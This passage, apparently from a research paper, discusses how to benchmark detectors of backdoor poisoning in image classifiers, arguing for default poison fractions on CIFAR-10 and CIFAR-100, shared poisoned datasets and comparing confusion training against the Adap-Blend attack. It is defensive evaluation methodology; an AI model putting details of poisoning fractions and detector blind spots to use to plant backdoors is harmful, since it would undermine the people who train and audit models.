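If every paper included results at the same poison fraction, readers could compare a new detector with older ones without rerunning them all. This would save a lot of computing, which is one reason Abad and colleagues call for a public list of baseline results. A shared fraction also makes it harder for researchers to choose one that suits their own method, although they might still tune the method to the shared fraction.

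For CIFAR-10, a poison fraction of 1% is a better default than 5% or 10%, because most of the standard attacks still work and the poisoned images make up only about a tenth of the target class. The same fraction would be a poor default for CIFAR-100, where the poisoned images would make up half of the target class or, in a clean-label attack, all of it. A default therefore has to specify the dataset and the within-class fraction too.

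Even then, the results may not be comparable. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Qi and colleagues, confusion training found at least 84% of the poison from Adap-Blend at a poison fraction of 0.3%, with only 250 clean images. In *SCR*, confusion training had 300 clean images and Adap-Blend had a poison fraction of 1%, which should have made the poison easier to find, but it found none. The difference must come from something else, such as the network, the trigger settings or how each team ran the detector.

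Shared models and poisoned datasets would remove many of these differences. A sensible compromise is to test every attack at the default fraction on shared data, then use the smaller sweep to find the detection floor for a few attacks. Readers could compare the default results with other papers, and the sweep would show whether the same ranking holds when an attacker uses less poison.
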